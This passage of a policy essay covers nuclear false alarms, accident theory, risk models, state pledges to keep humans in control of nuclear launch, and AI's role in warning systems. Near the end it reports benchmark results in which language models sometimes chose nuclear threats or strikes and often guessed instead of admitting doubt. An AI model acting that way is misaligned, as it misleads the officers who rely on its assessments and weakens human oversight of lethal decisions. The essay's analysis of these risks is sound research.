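None of the three senators at that hearing asked who would authorize an interception. In September 2026, Guetlein said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move toward "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026). Gopalaswamy and Dant support the program but think there is no time for a human to decide on each shot. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, argued that the system must decide without human input, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025). A contractor quoted by Defense One (2025) proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop, so that two could do the work of a dozen.

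Congress has imposed a different kind of limit. The defense policy bill for 2026 described the decision to engage a target as an "inherently governmental function" that only federal employees or the armed forces may perform, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*. The provision was aimed at companies that hoped to own the shield and rent it to the Pentagon. It limits who may make the decision but does not plainly require a person to approve each shot, so an officer who switched on an automatic mode might satisfy it.

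If the system works as Guetlein describes, the most important decision may be when to leave the peacetime setting. A surprise attack would begin while people were still approving each shot, and their approval would use up minutes of the time in which a missile's motor is burning. To avoid that delay, commanders would have to increase the automation before an attack, most likely during a crisis, when a mistaken interception would be hardest to explain.

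## What near misses can and cannot prove

Parnas objected that a missile shield would have no record of use to justify trusting it. Missile warning systems do have such a record, including decades of alarms, none of which led to a nuclear launch. Some people take this record as proof that the safeguards work, while others see it as a list of times when nuclear war nearly began.

A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but would have if something else had also gone wrong. Disaster forecasters use the term differently. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, defines a false alarm as a warning with no event, and a near miss as a potentially harmful event that came without a warning. In nuclear command, a false alarm is itself the hazard, so the same event can be both a false alarm and a near miss.

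Analysts can agree on what happened in a near miss and still disagree about how close it came to a launch, because that depends on how likely the further failures needed for a launch were. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that American and Russian missile crews each twice came close to launching because of false alarms. Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger of the 1983 alarm that Petrov rejected, because the higher command posts would probably have recognized it as false.

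A false alarm that someone catches is evidence of both danger and safety, since it shows that such alarms occur and that a safeguard worked at least once. Whether it should make people more or less worried depends on what they believed before. The false alarm at NORAD in November 1979 gave people reason to worry more if they had thought its computers could never display a false attack, and less if they had expected the officers to panic.

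### Two theories of accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems are prone to disaster when they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for stopping a fault. Perrow argued that small faults in a system with both properties would eventually combine into an accident. He called such accidents normal because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

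A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations such as air traffic control centers and aircraft carriers that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. This high-reliability school attributed their safety to backup equipment and people, constant training, authority for people on the spot to make decisions, learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first.

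Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a favorable case for the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan found enough serious failures to conclude that Perrow's theory explained the history better. For example, on October 28, 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the two events, each harmless alone, combined to produce the false report.

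Sagan also argued that redundancy can create new kinds of failure. In the 1960s SAC kept a B-52 bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications with it failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had gone off near the radar, it could have destroyed the station and cut its links, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

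The June 1980 alarms were a milder example. NORAD sent filler messages to check that its lines were working, and a faulty chip corrupted them. But redundancy also exposed the November 1979 attack warning as false, when satellites and radars reported directly to several command posts. Backups also differ in the damage they can do, and a second sensor feed that only informs an officer can do much less than an aircraft carrying bombs. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to ask what each backup could do if it failed, but it gives little reason to have fewer of them.

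Podvig thinks nuclear command has the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow described, but the coupling was partly a choice. Planning to fire before the first impact makes the coupling tight, and the Soviets loosened it by planning to wait for nuclear explosions. People sometimes loosened it further by ignoring procedure. In the mid-1970s, Podvig writes, a malfunction sent about thirty command posts of the Soviet rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one post, at division level, obeyed. The rest recognized the mistake. Human judgment succeeded in this case, but it is unclear how many posts would have hesitated over a genuine order.

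According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also complained that defense officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape because this spared them from admitting organizational failings, and that they had persuaded themselves the system was "foolproof". The aftermath of June 1980 only partly fits this account. Hart and Goldwater list repairs that went well beyond the chip, including an audit of more than 400 circuits that found and corrected wiring errors. They also report that before June nobody had kept records of false data sent by computers or communications equipment, although NORAD's spokesmen thought it might happen two or three times a year. This lack of records supports Sagan, because it would have made it hard to learn from earlier failures.

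### Control or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people caught the machine's error before anyone did anything irrevocable. A commentary in Warrior Maven, a defense news outlet, calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. Weiner (2023) describes the general assumption behind such arguments as being that deterrence fails "safe," meaning that when something goes wrong, technical safeguards work and leaders choose not to fire.

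The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas instead attributes much of the outcome to luck. His *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. The distinction matters for forecasts because if people controlled the outcome, their methods may work again, but past luck gives no future protection. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *The reason we haven’t had nuclear disasters isn’t careful planning. It’s luck* compares relying on the record to "betting our luck won’t run out in the future".

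One way to separate luck from control is to imagine a chance circumstance had been different and ask whether the outcome would have changed. In June 1980 the chip sent different numbers to different command posts, which helped officers recognize that the data was false. If the numbers had matched, NORAD's own screen would still have shown no attack, so that piece of luck was probably unnecessary. In November 1979 the officers relied on sensor feeds that engineers had built for such situations, which was a form of control. General Perroots's advice not to raise American readiness during Able Archer was closer to luck, because he gave it without knowing that Moscow might fear an attack.

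It was also lucky that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not coincide with a crisis, because no safeguard prevented that. The officers' success is therefore good evidence of how they handled false data in peacetime, but much weaker evidence of how they would have handled it in a crisis.

### What 147 harmless conferences show

Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 147 conferences about possible threats and no missile attack conferences. If each of the 147 had the same independent chance *p* of leading to a missile attack conference, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁷. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.02, so the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is about 2 percent.

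Two percent of the 98 conferences a year is about two. The record is therefore as compatible with a system that would bring the president into a missile attack conference twice a year on average as with one that would never do so.

The number of conferences does not affect the upper bound on the yearly rate. For an event that has not happened, the upper bound on its probability per trial is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With 147 conferences in 1.5 years, the yearly bound is (3 ÷ 147) × (147 ÷ 1.5), where the 147s cancel to leave two a year. Only a longer period without the event lowers the bound. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by a Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983, which add up to 999 conferences on possible threats. There was no missile attack conference in those seven years either, so the bound falls to about 0.4 a year.

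The assumption of equal and independent chances is doubtful. A satellite detection of an expected Soviet test is very different from an unexplained track in a crisis, and one faulty device can cause several alarms in a week. For a missile attack conference to lead to war, the president would also have to believe the warning and order a launch. No American president had ever been in that position, so there were no trials from which to estimate how likely this was.

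Very low probabilities are even harder to confirm. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If that means once in a million years, confirming it at the same level of confidence would take about three million years without such a launch. The designers could only argue for their figure from the system's design.

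### Models of an accidental war

No accidental nuclear war has occurred, so researchers have tried to estimate the probability of one from the steps that might lead to it. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers use this method for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that it is much harder to apply to deterrence.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled whether an alarm could be resolved before the time to decide ran out. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that if both sides adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises would happen.

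The time available to decide has an enormous effect in a model of this kind. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *y* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is

e^(−w/y)

If alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, about 0.3 percent would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, but 42 percent would after three. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. The chance that at least one alarm would be still unresolved at the decision deadline would be about 7 percent if the deadline were always 20 minutes, and almost 100 percent if it were always three.

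Marsh criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and for treating retaliation as automatic if one took too long to resolve. She explained that the yearly count had risen from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983 because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Her objections are strong for peacetime, but a crisis might have made ordinary alarms more dangerous. According to a supplement to the model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false sensor report could be enough to produce a high-confidence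 assessment.

Marsh's own estimate was at the other extreme. She assumed that the president would fire only if both satellites and radars reported an attack, that false alarms came at random once a year, and that each lasted 30 minutes. Two alarms had to overlap by at least three minutes to leave time for a launch, so the second had to start within 27 minutes of the first. Dividing the 525,600 minutes in a year by 27 gives an average wait of 19,467 years for such an overlap.

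This figure depends almost entirely on the alarms being independent. If one in 1,000 came from a common-mode failure, a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would drop to less than 1,000 years. Marsh also wrote that the sensor site had shown no launch in any of the six false alarms she counted from 1978 to 1980. She was wrong about at least two, because the Mount Hebo radar had itself reported a missile and the Kuril missiles were real.

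Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built the most detailed of these models in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could end in a mistaken launch. For each kind of alarm, they multiplied its yearly rate by the chance of each further failure needed for a launch, then added the results. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

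| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| American-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders fire on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
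| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

The mean estimate was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, and the median was 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. The median fell to 0.3 percent under the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times.

The weakest input is the chance that leaders would fire, which rests on little evidence about leaders. The 33 percent comes from a formula that first treats every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusts for one occasion on which leaders did not fire. If Podvig is right to doubt that Yeltsin used his briefcase that day, there were no cases to count, and the formula gives 50 percent. Removing a supposed near miss from the history would thus raise the model's estimate of the chance that leaders would start a war.

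The model's estimate of the warning staff's reliability has a similar problem. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because the staff then had a shorter record of correctly dismissing them. The model also treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Russia would in fact wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the model greatly overestimates the risk of a Russian launch on a false warning.

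Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. Their comparisons are more useful than the individual estimates. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. The direction of that effect does not depend on exactly how likely a president is to fire.

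Other estimates are also near 1 percent, but they add less support than independent estimates would. Hellman put the annual risk of nuclear war from all causes at about that level. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, calculated that the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50 percent, or just over 1 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and all of these researchers relied on the same short history.

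Barrett and colleagues also compared their result with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no inadvertent war occurred. Those years count against a yearly risk above 8 percent but say little about lower ones:

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 37 years without one |
|---|---|
| 8% | 5% |
| 2% | 47% |
| 0.9% | 72% |
| 0.02% | 99% |

The peace was only about twice as likely with a risk of 0.02 percent as with a risk of 2 percent, which is a hundred times higher. Someone who strongly favored either figure beforehand would have little reason to switch.

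### Who wrote the record

All these estimates depend on an incomplete record. The false alarm of May 28, 1980, became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memorandum from Brown to Carter. NORAD's official counts may also be too low. They show two threat assessment conferences in 1978, but in a memo about the alarm of June 21, Odom called it the third that year. The current American warning rules are public only in a redacted version, which the Nautilus Institute analyzed.

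People who witnessed an incident often had reasons to slant their accounts. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, suspects that many incidents remain unknown because individuals wanted to avoid blame. This would make the past look safer than it was. Memoirs and campaigns can make it look more dangerous, because an alarm that nearly caused a nuclear war makes a better story than one that several command posts would have dismissed. These biases do not necessarily cancel out, since one hides incidents and the other exaggerates famous ones.

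The Soviet record is much thinner. Podvig calls documentary evidence of accidents "virtually nonexistent" and relies mainly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. He may be too confident, since even in the United States, where researchers had far better access to documents, false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed virtually unknown for many years. He is less sure whether the Soviet and Russian forces learned from their mistakes, because secrecy kept different parts of the nuclear establishment from comparing incidents.

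If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to record it. A historian would therefore probably find that people had contained every past alarm even in a much more dangerous world. This bias is only partial, because some people would probably have survived to write about the war. It affects counts of lesser failures much less, but NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

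## Government promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

The record of past alarms is too limited to show how much human judgment reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have nevertheless promised to keep people in control as their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The seven states broadly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons but differ considerably on the steps before and after that decision.

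### The wordings and their legal force

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most later American statements borrow from that paper.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Political statement |
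| American Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | Executive policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| American defense authorization law for 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Statute declaring a policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | National policy |
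| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | National policy |
| American report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Executive policy |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", where human judgment plays "a decisive role" | National policy |

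Most of these governments could drop their promises without breaking any law. The American promise is formally an exception because it is in a statute, Section 1638, which only Congress can repeal. But the statute declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, which is weaker than a prohibition. Clifford Johnson's failed suit against launch on warning suggests that courts would be reluctant to enforce even a stricter law.

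In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and guarantee that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but the Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

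Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quoted their own pledge approvingly. One likely reason is that it asked for more than the pledge did. A government that means to keep a promise may still not want to explain to foreigners how it keeps it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian research institute ORF, interprets the nuclear-armed states' votes as an effort to avoid future constraints. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". That statement concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general, but the objection applies to both resolutions.

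The United States and China have since added to their 2024 understanding. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

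As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but is weaker than the 2024 understanding, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

### Which steps the promises cover

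The American statute has the narrowest wording. It protects human action in executing the president's decisions, so it covers only how an order is transmitted and carried out. The government would still comply if a computer detected an attack, assessed it and recommended a reply, as long as a crew turned the keys. The Biden and Xi wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The joint paper of 2022 goes much further, because the word "informing" covers warning and assessment. How much further depends on which actions are "critical", a term the three governments did not define. On a strict reading, the promise was impossible to keep when they made it, because since the early decades of missile warning computers have discarded most sensor signals before anyone sees them, and few actions do more to inform a president than this filtering.

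The Arms Control Association treats the Trump administration's report of May 2026 as a reaffirmation of the earlier promise. The report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which had required a person for every critical action. Without that phrase, a single officer somewhere between the sensors and the president might be enough. The omission may only be an editor's abbreviation, but the new wording would make it easier for a government to automate more of the assessment.

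Russia has promised human judgment a "decisive role" but has not specified at which step. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That complaint is fair, since *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also finds no shared understanding of human control or of being in or on the loop. However, "decisive role" is no easier to define than the terms Russia opposed.

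China's white paper calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons systems to remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording addresses weapons that act without orders but has little bearing on a leader who gives an order because a warning computer was wrong.

Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined "in the loop" to mean that a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. That definition works for an air defense battery, but it is hard to apply to a warning computer, which selects no targets and can still lead a president to believe that missiles are coming.

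### Trying the wordings on Cold War cases

If Perimeter's bunker officers could refuse to launch, as Yarynich maintained, the system left the decision to people and would have satisfied the Biden and Xi wording. The fully automatic trigger that Akhromeyev rejected looks like a plain violation. But the wording does not specify how far in advance a person may decide, so a government could defend even that design by arguing that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on. A judge in Johnson's case had reasoned in much the same way.

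Perimeter meets the standard in the 2022 joint paper less well. The officers would have relied mainly on its sensors, so people would have had little control over the information the officers received. Human control over execution is also doubtful, because the command rockets could launch ICBMs without any action by the missile crews. The Soviet government could have replied that launching the command rockets was a human action and that everything afterwards was mechanical, like the flight of the missile itself.

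Russia's 2026 report adds a promise of strict oversight by "the country's highest military and political leadership". That promise is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, if the system is still in service, because if the leaders are dead, they can only have exercised oversight beforehand.

Starting bomber engines in June 1980 would not have broken any of the promises about launch decisions, because nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon and starting engines neither informs nor executes such a decision. Only the General Assembly's wording clearly covers the fault that led to the engine starts, because it applies to the whole command system. NORAD's staff could hardly oversee the messages involved, because they had no way to see them.

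The joint paper is more useful for assessing the alarm of November 1979, when NORAD's computers automatically sent a simulated attack to other command posts. Nobody controlled that transmission, which informed the people who would have briefed the president. By 1981, NORAD's commander released all outgoing warnings, an arrangement that would have met the paper's promise. The paper's wording can therefore be used to distinguish a bad arrangement from a better one when it is applied to a particular step.

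A president who ordered a launch after looking at one display could have kept nearly every promise in the table, because a person would have made the decision and crews would have carried it out. None of the quoted commitments requires a second kind of sensor, an adviser who has seen the raw data, or a minimum time for thought. Dual phenomenology, the technical rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm a warning, protects against a launch based on one mistaken display much better than a general promise of human control does.

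Defenders could answer that the promises are meant to rule out a launch that no person ordered, not to prevent bad human decisions, and that a rival can understand their wording. On a natural reading, the promises exclude the automated American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, and that has some value. But the false alarms described so far would have reached a president through human officers, so ruling out a machine's launch order leaves most of the historical danger in place.

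### What AI does in American warning and command

American commanders have described AI's role in nuclear operations mainly in general terms. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes two heads of Strategic Command. One said in October 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they helped analyze and interpret vast streams of data. Such data could include anything from maintenance records to signs of an attack.

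Two projects are more specific, and both concern early warning. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

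The older software at Mount Hebo apparently failed at that task in 1979. A program that does it better would spare officers some dangerous minutes. How much authority they lose depends on what the program does with a doubtful track. An officer can disagree if it labels the track "probably debris" and leaves it on the screen, but nobody can if it removes the track.

Combining data creates a different risk, the loss of an independent check on warnings. In November 1979, American officers dismissed a false warning of attack because the satellites and radars reported to them separately from NORAD's computers. A program that merged every source into one picture could improve the picture on an ordinary day but remove that check, unless the separate feeds remained.

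Agahi also suggests that AI could recognize faulty sensors by spotting unusual readings, and notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Checking sensors would probably have helped little in the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors were working and the errors arose in NORAD's computers and communications equipment. To catch those errors, a monitor would have had to compare the outgoing messages with the sensor data, which a much simpler program could have done.

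Other uses of AI are further from the launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, identifies possible benefits in planning and in predictive maintenance (repairing equipment before it breaks). Planning is the more concerning of the two because it determines what a president can choose from. Kimball reports that some advocates of AI want it to offer leaders a menu of responses and targets during an attack. The president would still choose, much as SAGE's operators chose among weapons the computer had proposed, but from options that software had selected.

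Congress has so far been more willing to restrict the use of AI in the launch decision than in nuclear targeting. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense law for 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2025 law had only stated a policy. The committee did not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill that month.

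### How anyone could check

A rule is easier to audit if it names a step that leaves a record. If the rule is "NORAD's commander must release every outgoing warning," an auditor could check the logs to see whether the commander did. "Human judgment plays a decisive role" is harder to audit because it names no such step.

Some provisions in the Senate draft can be checked. Developers would have to give operators of autonomous and AI systems a way to intervene and take manual control, and keep records of how the systems selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false data from NORAD's computers, so a similar reporting requirement could have exposed the problem earlier if it covered warning systems as well as weapons.

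The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. According to NTI, AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. NTI also doubts that human control of the launch is enough if leaders depend on AI to assess the threat.

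The obvious objection is that a detailed account of who checks which data would show an enemy what to corrupt. The reviews of NORAD's false alarms suggest that a country can manage this risk when it reviews its own system. Hart and Goldwater, like the GAO, examined the warning system from outside the Air Force and published their main findings. A modern reviewer would have a harder job, because the rules inside a machine-learning program are not written out in readable form and can change with each retraining.

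A domestic review would do much less to reassure a foreign government, which might suspect that the published version left out the worst findings. Foreign inspection of software is harder still. Kimball favors a freeze on launchers partly because each side could verify it from a distance, as satellites can count missile silos, but satellite images don't show which program is running in a bunker. Inspectors who examined the program couldn't be sure that the same one was running the next day, and a thorough inspection would expose its weaknesses to the country most likely to exploit them.

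*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that governments limit themselves. Kimball considers changeable national policies inadequate and wants new laws and international agreements. Which approach is better depends on what the limit is for. A careful rule helps a country that fears its own false alarms even if its rivals don't adopt one, so it doesn't need to inspect them. But if the country fears a rival's automated launch system, it needs evidence about the rival, and a voluntary promise provides little evidence.

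Kimball also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approved it. One version would keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. This is among the more practical proposals because engineers can check that two systems are disconnected more easily than they can check a program's reasoning. The false alarm of June 1980 shows the limit of disconnection. NORAD's computers were not wired to the engines of SAC's bombers, but an officer with standing instructions passed along the computers' false warning.

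The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends that the major nuclear-armed states start with a formal commitment to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and suggests that they could also hold technical talks on firebreaks. The new American and Chinese dialogue could host such talks, and the planned incident channel could be useful even if neither side ever shows the other its software. In 1979, Brezhnev's complaint about the November false alarm reached Washington four days after the event. If an AI fault caused an alert, a prompt explanation over the channel might persuade the other government not to raise its own alert level, though it would have to take the explanation on trust.

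## Which lessons carry over to modern AI

A promise to keep people in control is worth more if those people can catch the machine's mistakes. American officers did so in 1979 and 1980, and Petrov did so in 1983. It is tempting to conclude that a person could do the same with an AI system, but that conclusion depends on five premises about the Cold War alarms:

1. People had data that did not pass through the faulty machine.
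2. The machine's errors looked wrong.
3. The people on duty knew that an attack was unlikely.
4. The machine pursued no aim of its own.
5. There was some time to check.

Not all of these held even then. Petrov had almost no independent data when he made his decision, and the simulated attack of November 1979 looked convincing. Modern AI could weaken them further. A learned model, whose rules come from training examples rather than a programmer, might merge all the sensor data into one assessment. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, might explain that assessment in fluent prose. An AI agent, which operates other software to carry out tasks in many steps, might act on it.

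### Asking the model again

An officer who doubted NORAD's display could look at a separate sensor feed. With a language model, someone who doubts its output can also ask it for its reasons, but the answer comes from the same model and the same data, so it is not a second piece of evidence, even though it may feel like one.

Asking the same question several times is a slightly better check. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight language models. It varied the country the model advised and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each one five times with the possible answers in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in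 others.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose an unstable answer, but it can't show that a stable one is right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. Comparing answers with a second company's model might be a better check. When Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should build nuclear weapons. These were policy questions without a correct answer, so the results don't show how often two models would misread the same falling rocket body.

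Neither kind of repetition replaces the separate sensor feeds of November 1979, so the first premise holds only if designers keep them.

### Errors that read like the truth

In June 1980 the number of missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen jumped from 2 to 200, which made no sense as an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that AI errors, by contrast, now tend to be plausible but false. A language model produces text that resembles its training examples, so a false warning from one would probably read much like a true one.

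The system could make up for this by reporting when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of something similar in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test asks factual questions on more than 40 topics and lets the model decline to answer. Correct answers gain points, wrong ones lose points, and declining leaves the score unchanged. At launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

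The firm also calculates how often a model guesses on the questions that it can't answer correctly. To see what this rate means for a user, suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but guess on different shares of the rest:

| Guessing rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 29% |
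| 5% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

The two models know equally much, but a hurried reader could safely take only one model's answers at face value. A low guessing rate isn't enough either, because a warning system needs both knowledge and the ability to admit doubt, and the two are separate. On one of Artificial Analysis's 2026 leaderboards, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, 1 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 67 percent.

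The test covers facts that a model recalls from training, a very different task from reading a radar track. A program that classifies tracks can report probabilities, which engineers can compare with the outcomes of known rocket launches. This makes the probabilities easier to calibrate for space launches and missile tests, but not for an attack.

### What 99 percent would mean

The officers of 1979 knew that real attacks were extremely rare. A learned model accounts for this only if its designers build it in, which is difficult. They have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they would have to train the model on simulated ones, and attacks would probably be far more common in the training data than in the real world.

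Suppose that half of the training examples are attacks, and that the model learns to report a 99 percent chance of attack for a certain pattern of signals. The pattern is then 99 times as likely in an attack as without one. If the real chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before the signals arrived, the chance afterwards is

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Engineers can correct for this if they have a good estimate of the real chance. But an officer who sees "99 percent" above a well-written paragraph of reasons may not know whether they made the correction. The readers of RYaN's reports made a related mistake when they treated a blood drive as a sign of war.

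### Do people follow bad advice?

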